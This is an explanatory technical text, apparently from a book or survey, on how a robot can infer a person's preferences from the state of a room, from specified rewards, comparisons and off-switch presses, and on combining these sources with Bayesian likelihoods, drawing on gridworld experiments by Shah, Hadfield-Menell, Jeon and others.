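Shah and colleagues tested the sum in small grids. For each grid they wrote a true reward and a specified reward, which left out part of the true reward in all but one case. They ran RLSP on the state Alice had left behind, added the inferred reward to the specified one, and measured the true reward the robot then collected as a fraction of the maximum possible.

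They compared this with three other methods. One robot simply optimised the specified reward. Another also paid a penalty for any change in the features since it started:

$$r(s) = r_{\text{specified}}(s) - \mu\, \lVert f(s) - f(s_0) \rVert$$

Here $\mu$ is the weight on the penalty, and the double bars denote the distance between the present features and the original ones. The third robot used relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018. It penalizes the robot for making states harder to reach than they would have been if the robot had done nothing. The robot gets no penalty for walking across a room, because it can walk back, but it gets one for breaking a vase, because it can then never return to a state with the vase intact.

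Each method has a weight that trades the task off against everything else. Shah and colleagues tuned this weight for every method, so a failure in the table is unlikely to come from a badly chosen weight. In these runs, RLSP also had access to Alice's starting state.

| Test | Specified reward alone | Deviation penalty | Relative reachability | Specified plus state-inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
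| Room with vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Batteries, easy | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Batteries, hard | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Far-away vase | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the room with the vase, every method except optimizing the specified reward alone kept the vase intact. The deviation penalty worked because the number of broken vases is one of the features, and relative reachability worked because the damage is permanent.

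The second grid adds a toy train that runs along a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The train's position is a feature, so the deviation penalty counts every move of the train as a change. With this penalty, the robot broke the train at once to keep it in one place, which is the kind of interference that Amodei and colleagues had warned about. Relative reachability doesn't penalize the train's movement, which would have happened anyway, but does penalize breaking it, which can't be undone. RLSP penalized broken trains but put no weight on any particular train position, because none helped to explain the state of the room.

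The apple grid has three trees and a basket with two apples in it, and the specified reward is zero everywhere. All behaviour scores equally under that reward, so the robot using it alone acted arbitrarily. The two penalties can only lower the reward, and neither of the robots using them picked any apples. RLSP inferred a positive weight on apples in the basket, a negative weight on apples still on the trees and a small positive weight on carrying an apple, and its robot continued harvesting. This shows that RLSP can recover a task, but it doesn't test adding the two rewards, because the specified reward that λ multiplies is zero.

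In the battery grids, the train is unbreakable but runs on batteries. One of Alice's two batteries is gone, and she can't get more. She wants the robot at the purple door and the train running. The specified reward includes both in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version. Both penalties count taking a battery as damage, so with either one the robot delivered the battery only in the easy version, and only when the penalty was small. With the combined reward, the robot picked up the battery in both versions, waited at the purple door and left only to make the delivery. This is the best evidence for inferring a reward instead of penalising change, since doing what Alice wants requires the robot to use up something irreplaceable.

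RLSP also inferred that Alice doesn't want batteries. The robot sees only a running train and a missing battery, so it can hardly tell a dislike of batteries from a wish to keep the train running. The mistake does no harm in this grid, because the only thing to do with a battery is to put it in the train, but the same weight might lead the robot to throw batteries away in a room with a bin.

The robot with the combined reward broke the far-away vase, because RLSP was given Alice's starting position and so inferred almost no penalty for breaking it, but the deviation penalty and relative reachability protected the vase without any evidence about Alice. They would also protect a vase in a house where nobody has ever lived, whereas RLSP needs a person to have been acting there. A designer could add a penalty to the combined reward to cover such cases, but the robot might then not use the battery.

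These results show that a suitable λ existed in each grid where the sum succeeded, but not how a robot would find it. Tuning λ requires someone who can tell good behaviour from bad. The researchers could do this easily because they had written the true reward themselves. Nobody has written it for Alice's house, and if somebody had, the robot wouldn't need to infer it. Shah and colleagues also designed the grids to show what RLSP can do, and chose features that included the things Alice cared about.

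In the later work on larger environments, Lindner and colleagues say that Deep RLSP could also help a robot avoid side effects, but they didn't combine its reward with a specified one.

### Using the request as a prior

RLSP already has a prior, the Gaussian centred on zero that stops the weights from growing forever. Shah and colleagues tried centring it on the specified reward instead. RLSP then looks for weights that explain the room without straying far from what Alice asked for, and the result is the final reward, with nothing left to add:

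$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \arg\max_\theta \left[ \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) - \frac{\lVert \theta - \theta_{\text{specified}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} \right]$$

The prior's standard deviation, $\sigma$, now controls the trade-off. The larger it is, the further the weights can move from the request to fit the evidence from the room.

Alice didn't mention the vase, so its weight in the specified reward is 0, and the prior treats 0 as the most likely value. Suppose that the evidence from the room, taken alone, points to −3 with a standard deviation of 1. (RLSP's likelihood isn't really Gaussian, but treating it as one keeps the arithmetic short.) The combined weight is then an average of −3 and 0 in which the narrower of the two distributions counts for more:

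$$\theta_{\text{vase}} = -3 \cdot \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}$$

Suppose also that the request gives the purple door a weight of 1, while the evidence from the room points to 0 with the same standard deviation. The table shows the results for four widths of the prior. The last column shows the result of adding the two rewards with λ = 1, when RLSP uses a prior of the same width centred on zero to infer its weights.

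| σ | Vase weight, either method | Door weight, prior centred on the request | Door weight, sum with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.94 | 1 |

As the prior narrows, the penalty for breaking the vase nearly disappears. The prior amounts to assuming that Alice doesn't care about the vase because she didn't mention it, which is the mistake the inferred reward was supposed to correct.

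Adding the rewards has the same problem, since it also relies on a prior to keep the inferred weights finite. A prior centred on zero and a prior centred on Alice's request are identical for any feature she didn't mention, so both methods shrink the vase weight by the same amount and differ only on the features she did mention.

Even that difference is smaller than it looks. In this simplified example the weights under the request-centred prior can be rewritten as

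$$\theta_{\text{final}} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + 1}\left( \theta_{\text{room}} + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \theta_{\text{specified}} \right)$$

where $\theta_{\text{room}}$ stands for the weights that the room's evidence points to before any prior pulls on them. The factor in front scales every weight equally, so it doesn't change which behaviour is best. What remains is a weighted sum with λ = 1/σ². A prior with σ = 0.5 is the same as adding the request with λ = 4, and choosing σ is no easier than choosing λ.

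The equivalence breaks down when the room is more informative about some features than others, as real rooms are. The prior method leaves Alice's request almost intact on features where the room provides weak evidence, but overrides it where the evidence is strong. This is a problem because strong evidence from a room is mostly evidence for keeping things as they are. If Alice has kept her desk by the window for years and now asks the robot to move it, the prior method will give her request the least weight, even though this is the kind of request she most needs the robot to follow.

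Shah and colleagues compared the two methods in the vase room, the train grid and the battery grid. For the prior method, they varied the width of the Gaussian prior centred on the specified reward. For the additive method, they held λ at 1 and varied the width of the Gaussian prior centred on zero, since a wider prior allows larger inferred weights and so has much the same effect as a smaller λ. They left out the apples environment, where the specified reward is zero and the two methods are identical.

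The robots often behaved identically with an ordinary planner, which always takes the best action and so changes its behaviour only when the weights cross some threshold. The researchers therefore repeated the test with planners that sometimes take worse actions, at two levels of noise, so that small differences in the weights would affect the scores. The methods still performed very similarly, though there was some evidence that the sum was slightly more robust to the choice of width. One possible reason, based on the table above, is that the door weight falls towards zero under the prior method as the prior widens but stays at 1 in the sum, and a noisy planner pursues a small reward less reliably.

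Adding the rewards also has a practical advantage, because each reward only has to return a number for each state. The prior method requires both rewards to use the same features, since it centres each inferred weight on the corresponding weight in the specified reward. With the sum, an engineer could write the specified reward as a program that checks whether the dishes are clean and add it to an inferred reward about vases and carpets.

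### Why the prior is not a principled answer

Shah and colleagues argue that starting from the reward Alice requests and updating on what the robot sees is not proper Bayesian reasoning, though it looks like it, because the prior is wrong. A Gaussian centred on the request assumes that, before the robot looks at the room, the reward Alice has been pursuing there is probably close to the one she gives the robot. But she is probably making the request because she wants something to change, so it will differ in a predictable direction from the reward that explains the room.

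Suppose Alice asks the robot to clean her living room because it is messy. The prior based on her request puts a high weight on cleanliness, but someone with that preference would usually have a clean room. RLSP therefore counts the mess as evidence against the preference and lowers the weight, and it does so more the longer Alice is assumed to have lived there.

Moving the prior away from Alice's request wouldn't help. Shah and colleagues point out that the request needs a high prior probability, or the final reward won't make the robot do any of what she asked.

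Shah's dissertation reverses the roles by inferring the prior from the state of the room, but the order alone makes no difference under Bayes' rule. The important step is to model how people come to make requests, including how the state of the room affects what they ask for. A Gaussian centered on the request doesn't represent why Alice asked. Inverse reward design, which treats a specified reward as evidence about the true reward, supplies part of the needed model.

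### Separating Alice's task from the conditions she respected

Part of the conflict arises because the state-inferred reward includes Alice's own goals from before the robot arrived, which the robot doesn't need. If she was walking to the black door, the inferred reward will favour reaching that door as well as keeping vases intact. Adding all of it to the reward for her new request gives the robot an incentive to go to the black door while it carries out that request.

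Shah and colleagues propose splitting the inferred reward into the task Alice was pursuing and the conditions she respected while pursuing it. The robot would then add only the conditions to her request:

$$r_{\text{final}}(s) = r_{\text{conditions}}(s) + \lambda\, r_{\text{specified}}(s)$$

They call these frame conditions, after the frame problem in AI, the need to state what stays the same as well as what changes. The proposal would also address their doubt about their own apple result, that a robot that learns tasks from a room might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice set.

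The split removes a source of conflict while still protecting the vase. But with only the conditions left, the robot in the apple grid would have no reason to pick apples. In the hard battery grid, the result would depend on how the split classified the running train. Delivering a battery was one of Alice's errands, but she ran it to keep something in the state she liked, and people easily forget to mention such things. The robot would also still need λ to decide what to do when Alice asks for a change to one of the conditions, such as replacing the carpet.

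A single list of inferred weights also doesn't show which weights belong to the task. If Alice is standing at the black door and the vase is whole, RLSP can give a positive weight to the door and a negative one to broken vases. To separate the task from the conditions, the robot needs to see tasks vary while the conditions stay the same. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest modelling several people who have their own tasks but share their conditions, or one person whose task changes over time. If five flatmates had each headed for a different door and none had broken the vase, reaching a particular door would be each person's task, and keeping the vase intact would be a condition they shared. Shah and Krasheninnikov also suggest representing the conditions as constraints and learning them separately.

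Researchers have since separated tasks from conditions using demonstrations instead of the state of a room. Shortly before RLSP appeared, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) had already posed the problem of learning a constraint that holds across several tasks. One of its examples is a self-driving car that has to avoid the scene of an accident wherever it is going. The method generates trajectories that would have served the known objective better than the demonstrations. On the assumption that the demonstrator had a reason to avoid these trajectories, it then searches for a set of forbidden states that rules them all out while still allowing the demonstrated ones.

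*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) extended this reasoning to neural networks. Its motivating example is a kitchen robot that shouldn't break plates, whether it is making toast or cleaning the dishes. The algorithm is given the reward for each task and alternates between two steps. It trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraint, then changes the constraint to penalise whatever the policy does and the expert doesn't. It ends up forbidding behaviour that would have earned a high reward but that the expert avoided.

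A learner that infers constraints from demonstrations of only one task tends to forbid too much. An expert making toast never opens the fridge, so a constraint against opening the fridge fits the demonstration perfectly. This error resembles the status quo bias, since in both cases the learner assumes a person wanted to avoid something they merely happened not to do. Demonstrations of other tasks correct it, because eventually one of them will involve opening the fridge.

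Kim and colleagues showed the effect in a maze. A simulated four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for it, and the learner had to infer where the walls were from experts heading for ten different goals. A constraint learned from one goal included walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered approximately the right maze.

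How many tasks this takes depends on the aim. To identify the constraint exactly, Kim and colleagues' proof requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, or 125 for a grid of 25 squares with five actions. Behaving safely on average is a more modest goal, and a large enough sample of tasks can achieve it if new tasks resemble the old ones, even without identifying the constraint everywhere.

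Some conditions don't suit a strict constraint, however. Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, give the example of electricity, which a household robot should use sparingly but not avoid altogether. They therefore learn the conditions as a reward and add it to the task reward, which is almost exactly the formula Shah and colleagues proposed. The shared part, which they call the common-sense reward, would also cover things like handling delicate objects with care and closing cupboard doors.

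The experiments tested the idea on a simulated robot arm with two simple conditions: moving the arm at a certain speed, and keeping the size of each action near a target value. To learn the shared reward, a network was trained to distinguish the experts' movements from those of policies still in training, given the known reward for each task.

When the network learned from one task with one target, the policy trained alongside it moved at the right speed, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished reward did not. The learned reward had a correlation of only 0.18 with the real one. Learning from several targets within one task gave a reward that worked for new targets, where the arm reached 82% to 93% of the intended speed, but on other tasks it reached only 20% to 50%. Learning from six tasks with five targets each gave a reward that carried over to a task the network had never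 seen. There the arm still completed the task 98.9% of the time and moved at 0.69, compared with 0.81 for an expert trained on the real reward and 0.32 for an arm trained on the task alone.

These results support Shah and Krasheninnikov's guess that varied tasks make the separation possible, although the conditions were much simpler than anything in Alice's house. They also suggest a way to avoid the problem of scale. Glazer and colleagues needed no λ when they trained a policy for a new task, because their network had learned the shared reward with the task rewards already in the formula. The experts' behaviour therefore showed how much of one reward was worth giving up for the other. RLSP could do the same if the robot knew what Alice had been trying to do and how much it was worth to her, provided that her new request used the same scale.

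Both methods require the reward for each task, which a robot that has just arrived in a room doesn't know. Glazer and colleagues also used 10,000 demonstrations per task. Kim and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Lindner, Chen and others that doesn't need the task rewards. It treats everything outside the demonstrated behaviour as unsafe and has the robot mix trajectories it has seen people take. Kim and colleagues object that such a robot can do badly on a new task because it can only replay old behaviour.

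Observing the environment repeatedly might provide some of the missing variety. Deep RLSP can already take several states as input, but it averages their gradients as if they all came from the same task. To separate the two parts, a modified version could instead assume that each evening's view of the living room has its own unknown task and that all the evenings share one set of conditions. This would work only if Alice did different things on different evenings and came close enough to the vase for its survival to be evidence that she wanted it intact.

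## One probability model for every source

Adding two rewards requires a combination weight because each reward has its own scale. A robot can avoid needing a weight by using the evidence behind the rewards instead. For any candidate reward function, it can calculate how probable Alice's room, her request and her answers would be if that were her true reward. Probabilities share a scale, so the robot can multiply them. Reward-rational choice, proposed by Jeon and colleagues, is a general method for calculating these probabilities.

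### Evidence as a choice

The recipe treats every piece of evidence as a choice from a set of options. When Alice compares two video clips, the options are in front of her. When she switches the robot off, the set is implicit: she could also have let it carry on. The reward function scores trajectories, so an option such as "off" has no reward of its own. A grounding function, $\psi$, therefore maps each option to the trajectory it stands for, or to several trajectories with a probability for each. The probability that Alice chooses option $c$ from the set $\mathcal{C}$ is then

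$$P(c \mid \theta) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c)}[r(\tau)]\right)}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \psi(c')}[r(\tau)]\right)}$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward along a trajectory and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the trajectories that the option stands for. This is the Boltzmann rule again, with the options written out.

| Evidence | Options | What an option stands for |
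|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two clips | The trajectory in the clip |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have performed | That trajectory |
| Switching off | Press the switch or do nothing | The robot stops where it is, or finishes what it was doing |
| Specified reward | Every reward function the designer could have written | The behaviour it produces in the environments the designer had in mind |
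| State of the room | Every state the room could be in | All the pasts that end in that state, weighted equally |

Suppose the robot is heading straight for the vase on an errand worth 2 to Alice, and a broken vase would reduce her reward by 3 if she cares about it. Switching the robot off gives her 0. Letting it continue gives her 2 if she is indifferent to the vase and −1 if she cares. With β = 1, she presses the switch with probability 0.119 if she is indifferent and 0.731 if she cares, so seeing her press it multiplies the odds that she cares by about 6.

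Instructions work the same way. Alice chooses among the sentences she could say, and each stands for all the trajectories consistent with it. A robot that stands still obeys "Do not go into the water", but if Alice had wanted it to stand still, she would probably have told it to. The robot can rule out that reading by comparing her words with what else she could have said.

The recipe is also most likely to go wrong when the set is implicit, because nobody observes it. The robot drew the wrong conclusion from Bob's untidy room because its list of his options left out the work he was busy with.

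### Summing over pasts or averaging them

To model the room, Shah and colleagues' RLSP adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the observed state. Jeon and colleagues' reward-rational choice instead treats the state as if Alice chose it directly from a set of options, where the value of each state is the average reward of the pasts that lead to it. This average is inside the exponential, so the two models usually give different answers.

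The two methods agree after a single passage through the vase room, because only one past leads to each outcome. They differ after three passages, when going round every time is the only past that leaves the vase intact and seven others break it. Those seven average about 1.7 straight crossings. With the earlier values for each straight crossing, 1 if Alice is indifferent and −2 if she cares, this average gives an intact vase a probability of 0.15 if she is indifferent and 0.97 if she cares. The odds that she cares are then about 6 to 1, whereas summing over pasts gives about 35 to 1.

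The average loses information because it replaces seven ways of breaking the vase with one typical way. It also gives every past equal weight, even those that are unlikely under the dynamics. If a cat knocks over most vases, the robot should learn little about Alice from a broken one, but the average doesn't depend on how often the cat does this. The sum over pasts is a better likelihood for the state of a room, and a robot can keep using it while applying reward-rational choice to the other sources.

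### The specified reward as evidence

The entry for specified rewards comes from an earlier method, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). The paper argues that a reward function is an observation about what its designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in the context where the designer wrote it. In the paper's example, a designer wants a robot to reach a pot of gold and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward function doesn't penalize it.

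Inverse reward design assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training environment, $\tilde{M}$:

$$P(\theta_{\text{specified}} \mid \theta, \tilde{M}) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \theta \cdot \tilde{\mathcal{F}}\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate for the true reward and $\tilde{\mathcal{F}}$ denotes the feature expectations of a robot that follows the specified reward in $\tilde{M}$. If $\tilde{M}$ contains no lava, the lava entry of $\tilde{\mathcal{F}}$ is zero, and the true weight on lava has no effect on the probability. The designer would have written the same reward whether she liked or disliked lava, so the zero weight she gave it is not evidence of her preference, and the robot's belief about lava stays at the prior. A plain list of weights can't distinguish an omission like this from indifference.

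Turning the formula into a probability takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to consider every reward the designer could have written and solve a planning problem for each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other treats the specified reward as a set of β demonstrations in the training environment and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. A higher β, meaning more trust in the designer, then amounts to more demonstrations.

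"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. In the test map, lava replaced some of the dirt and grass and covered 5% of the squares. Robots that took the specified reward literally stepped on lava much more often than robots that used inverse reward design. In a second test, the robot had two sensors that agreed during training but disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as the target. The robot using inverse reward design preferred a target on which both sensors agreed.

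A harder version gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square and no feature for lava. The robot using inverse reward design still avoided lava when the designer's reward was a linear function of the measurements. When a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, all the methods did worse. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the robot that took the reward literally. Inverse reward design had difficulty because it had to find a linear reward on the raw measurements that explained behaviour planned from the classifier's labels, and those labels aren't a linear function of the measurements.

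The robots avoided lava partly because they planned by sampling candidate rewards from the posterior and judging each step by whichever one scored it lowest. The posterior only left the weight on lava uncertain, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The state of a room can supply the missing information, because an intact vase is evidence about whether the weight on breaking vases is positive or negative.

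Shah has suggested running inverse reward design while the robot is in training, then using its posterior as the prior for RLSP once the robot is in the house. Optimising the resulting reward might then be enough, without planning for the worst case. Shah says the obstacle is that inverse reward design needs a training environment separate from the real world, while RLSP assumes a single complex environment in which people have been acting. The combination is also hard to test on maps like Lavaland, because nobody has arranged them to suit their own preferences.

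Both models fit an engineer who writes a reward in a laboratory and sends the robot to Alice's house, but they don't fit Alice, who makes her request in the room where the vase stands. Suppose the robot treats that room as the training environment and assumes she chose between a reward that ignores the vase, which sends the robot straight through, and one that protects the vase, which sends the robot around it. With the same values as before, she would choose the reward that ignores the vase with probability 0.731 if she is indifferent to it and 0.119 if she cares about it. Her silence would therefore multiply the odds that she cares by 0.163. If she had only forgotten the vase, this would be strong evidence for the wrong conclusion. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lists the training environment among the things the robot has to know, along with the rewards the designer could have chosen.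 For a spoken request, the relevant environment is closer to the part of the room Alice was thinking about, and the robot can't observe which part that was.

### Multiplying the evidence

Once each source has a likelihood, Bayes' rule combines them:

$$p(\theta \mid c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid \theta)$$

Odds are easiest to work with when there are two candidate rewards. The robot starts at even odds that Alice cares about the vase. The likelihood that the vase is intact after three passages is 0.68 if she cares about it and 0.019 if she doesn't, so seeing it intact raises the odds to about 35 to 1.

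The robot then shows Alice two clips. In one, a robot takes the fast route and topples a vase, and in the other it goes around the vase. Alice prefers the fast route. With the same values and β = 1, the probability that she would prefer it is 0.119 if she cares and 0.731 if she is indifferent. Her answer therefore multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.119 / 0.731, or 0.163.

| | Vase intact after one passage | Vase intact after three passages |
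|---|---|---|
| Odds from the room | 3.3 | 35 |
| Odds after her answer | 0.53 | 5.7 |
| Probability that she cares | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The same answer changes the robot's conclusion after one passage but not after three. The calculation doesn't require choosing a λ, because the strength of the evidence from the room follows from how many chances Alice had to break the vase. If she had preferred the detour, her answer would have multiplied the odds by 3.3, as much as one more careful passage. The calculation does still need a β for each source, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) recommends estimating it from data for each type of feedback.

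Jeon and colleagues tested the product on a simulated robot arm that had to balance efficiency against its distances from a person and from a table. They started with 1,371 candidate sets of weights. Many remained after they specified a reward that worked in two training environments, and some of these brought the arm too close to the person or the table in two other environments. After they added one improved trajectory and one comparison, all the remaining candidates produced correct behavior in all four environments.

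To simplify the calculation, they assumed a perfectly rational person, so each piece of evidence eliminated every reward inconsistent with it. This is risky when the evidence is mixed. In the vase room, Alice's detours would imply a penalty of at least 1 for a broken vase, and her preference for the fast clip would imply at most 1, leaving only a penalty of exactly 1. With a finite β, a surprising answer lowers the probability of a reward without eliminating it.

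*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to neural networks. The method learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, each with its own likelihood. The likelihood for stops, for example, assumes that a supervisor becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up. On a scale where a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100, policies trained on all four types of feedback scored between 93.5 and 100 across six simulated tasks.

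The main alternative is to learn a separate reward from each type of feedback and then combine them. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) does this with an ensemble covering six types. Combining separate rewards brings back the problem of scale. When Baur and colleagues averaged separately learned rewards, the score on one grid was 55, compared with 100 for their joint method.

Some of the gain came from having more feedback. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount fixed, a single informative type often beat a mixture on the small grids, though mixtures did as well or better on the continuous control tasks. None of their four feedback types is the state of a room, but the method can use any source that has a likelihood. All the feedback was simulated, so the scores don't show how well the method works when one thing a person does affects another.

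### When one piece of evidence depends on another

The product is correct only if the sources are conditionally independent given the true reward. Once the robot knows what Alice wants, in other words, seeing her room should not help it predict her request. The rule that needs no such assumption is

$$P(\text{room}, \text{request} \mid \theta) = P(\text{room} \mid \theta)\; P(\text{request} \mid \text{room}, \theta)$$

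and independence replaces the last factor with $P(\text{request} \mid \theta)$.

That replacement is doubtful here, because people forget to mention preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. To use invented numbers, suppose the vase looks safe half the time. If Alice cares about it, she mentions it in 10% of her requests when it looks safe and in 80% when it looks at risk. If she doesn't care, she never mentions it. A robot that ignores the room when it interprets her request expects her to omit the vase 55% of the time if she cares, so her silence lowers the odds that she cares from 35:1 to about 19:1. A robot that takes into account how safe the vase looked expects her to omit it 90% of the time if she cares, so the odds fall only to about 32:1. The intact vase is partly the reason for her silence, so the silence is weak evidence against her caring.

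Demonstrations can cause the opposite error. Suppose the robot films Alice walking round the vase on one of her three passages, and later looks at the room. The correct odds are 35 to 1, the same as from the room alone, because the filmed passage is one of the three that left the vase intact. Multiplying the odds by 3.3 for the film and by 35 for the room counts that passage twice and gives 115 to 1. If the robot had filmed all three passages, the final state of the vase would add no information, but multiplying would give more than 1,200 to 1.

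Keeping track of time prevents this error. The robot can record the state of the room first and treat it as the start of the demonstration, so the two pieces of evidence cover different periods. It then multiplies the probability of that state by the probability of what Alice did next.

A hidden common cause is harder to deal with. Alice may go round the vase out of habit, perhaps because a table used to block the direct route. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she has this habit and always goes round, whatever she thinks of the vase. Allowing for that, three passages give odds of only 3.5 to 1. One further demonstration, considered alone, would give 2.2 to 1, and multiplying the two gives 7.5 to 1. But if habit explains the first three detours it also explains the fourth. A calculation that includes the habit once for all four passages gives 3.3 to 1:

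$$P(\text{room}, \text{demonstration} \mid \theta) = \sum_h P(h)\, P(\text{room} \mid \theta, h)\, P(\text{demonstration} \mid \text{room}, \theta, h)$$

where $h$ says whether Alice has the habit. The fourth detour even lowers the odds slightly, because someone who was merely being careful would have slipped occasionally. More detours can't settle the matter, whereas asking Alice about the vase might.

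Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, measured the harm done by wrongly treating corrections as independent. Two robot arms carried a bag of groceries towards the wrong side of a table, and nine participants pushed the arms to redirect the bag without squeezing or stretching it. They could push only one arm at a time, so the first push distorted the bag and the second restored its shape. A robot that interpreted each push separately inferred from the first that the bag's shape didn't matter.

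This robot identified the right reward out of three candidates 31% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A robot that looked only at the final trajectory was right 53% of the time, and one that modelled the whole sequence was right 82% of the time. Results varied widely between participants, but the explanation is convincing because no sequence of single-arm pushes could have kept the bag in shape throughout.

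The successful model scored a sequence of $K$ corrections as a whole:

$$P(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_K \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left( \sum_{i=1}^{K} \alpha^{K-i} r(\tau_i) - \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert a_i \rVert^2 \right)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the robot's trajectory after the $i$-th push, $a_i$ is the push itself, $\alpha$ discounts earlier trajectories and $\gamma$ sets how heavily effort is penalised. A push that distorts the bag can score well if it leads to a good final trajectory. Normalising the formula requires the best sequence of pushes under each candidate reward. Li and colleagues computed these sequences in advance, which was feasible because there were few candidates.

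Independence is sometimes a reasonable approximation. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments instead of one reward for all of them, and multiplied the likelihoods from inverse reward design. Across two user studies, this took participants 51% less time on average, and in new environments the robots lost 70% less reward relative to the best possible behaviour. Their full formula makes each reward depend on the others, but they dropped this dependence by assuming that the designer considers each environment afresh. A designer who misunderstands one feature will probably repeat the mistake in every environment, but the environments had no shared history that would also make the rewards dependent.

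A room and a request about that room share a history, so a joint model of them would need to represent what Alice could see when she made the request, which past events each piece of evidence covers, and any habits or constraints that affect several pieces of evidence. Most of this information concerns Alice's circumstances, and the robot would have to get it from somewhere other than the room and the request.

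### The choice of feedback type

When a person can give feedback in several ways, the way they choose is also evidence of their preferences. Jeon and colleagues call this choice the meta-choice. Suppose Alice cares about the vase and may also object to the robot crossing a freshly polished floor on the detour. If the only feedback she can give is to switch the robot off, she does so with probability 0.731 whether or not she minds about the floor, so the robot can't learn from being switched off whether she minds.

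Now suppose she can also push the robot onto the detour, which completes the errand more slowly for a reward of 1. If she cares only about the vase, she will usually push, and the probability of switching off falls to 0.24. If she also cares about the polished floor, and crossing it lowers the reward by 3, the detour has a reward of −2 and she switches the robot off with probability 0.67. Pressing the switch now multiplies the odds that she cares about the floor by 2.7, because pushing would have been the better choice if she didn't.

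This example puts all three options in one set. Jeon and colleagues use two stages, in which the person first picks a type of feedback and then picks an option within it:

$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid \theta) \propto \exp\left(\beta_0\, \mathbb{E}[r(\tau) \mid \mathcal{C}_i]\right)$$

$\mathcal{C}_i$ is the set of options that one type offers, and the expectation is the average reward the person would get by using that type. A separate coefficient, $\beta_0$, sets how reliably people pick the best type. Someone might be good at choosing between pushing a robot and switching it off, but bad at pushing a heavy one.

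In a test of this idea, a simulated person could correct a robot or switch it off near lava. When every possible correction led through lava, switching the robot off made it more confident that lava was bad. When a safe correction was available and the person used it, the robot learned that reaching the goal was important. Robots that took the meta-choice (the person's choice of feedback type) into account lost less reward in new environments than robots that didn't, and the advantage grew with $\beta_0$. But when the simulated person picked feedback types at random, a robot that assumed the choice was deliberate did badly. People may also choose the off switch because it takes less effort than pushing the robot to correct it.

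Jeon and colleagues don't apply this reasoning to the state of the room, since Alice didn't arrange her furniture to send the robot a message. This exemption would be doubtful if she had tidied the room because she knew the robot would study it.

Modelling such teaching is risky because the person may not be teaching. Milli (2022), in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, considers a person showing a robot how to cross a park where walking on the grass may or may not be allowed. If it is allowed, a teacher would walk on the grass to show this, while someone who just wants to get across might still use the pavement. A robot that assumes the person is teaching will therefore treat walking on the pavement as strong evidence that grass is forbidden.

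Milli proves that wrongly assuming a person is teaching does more harm than wrongly assuming they aren't. Even with data from people who were trying to teach, a robot that assumed they weren't inferred their goals more accurately than one that assumed they were. Letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference, and models that predicted people's behaviour better sometimes led to worse inferences about what they wanted.

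## Deciding how much each source should count

When a robot multiplies likelihoods, the rationality coefficients act as weights on the sources. In the vase room, Alice left the vase intact through three passages and then preferred the clip in which a robot topples a vase. With β = 1 for both sources, the probability that she cares about the vase was 0.85. Now suppose the robot uses β = 2 for the comparison because it assumes people rarely make mistakes when choosing between two clips. It then expects her to prefer the clip with the toppled vase with probability 0.018 if she cares and 0.881 if she is indifferent. Her answer multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.020 instead of 0.163, and the probability falls to 0.42, so the robot concludes from the same evidence that she is more likely to be indifferent than to care.

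| β for the room | β for the comparison | Odds that she cares | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 1 | 1 | 5.7 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 0.92 |

The logarithm of the Boltzmann rule shows why β works as a weight:

$$\ln P(c \mid \theta) = \beta \cdot \text{value of } c - \ln \sum_{c'} \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } c') \approx -\beta \cdot (\text{value of the best option} - \text{value of } c)$$

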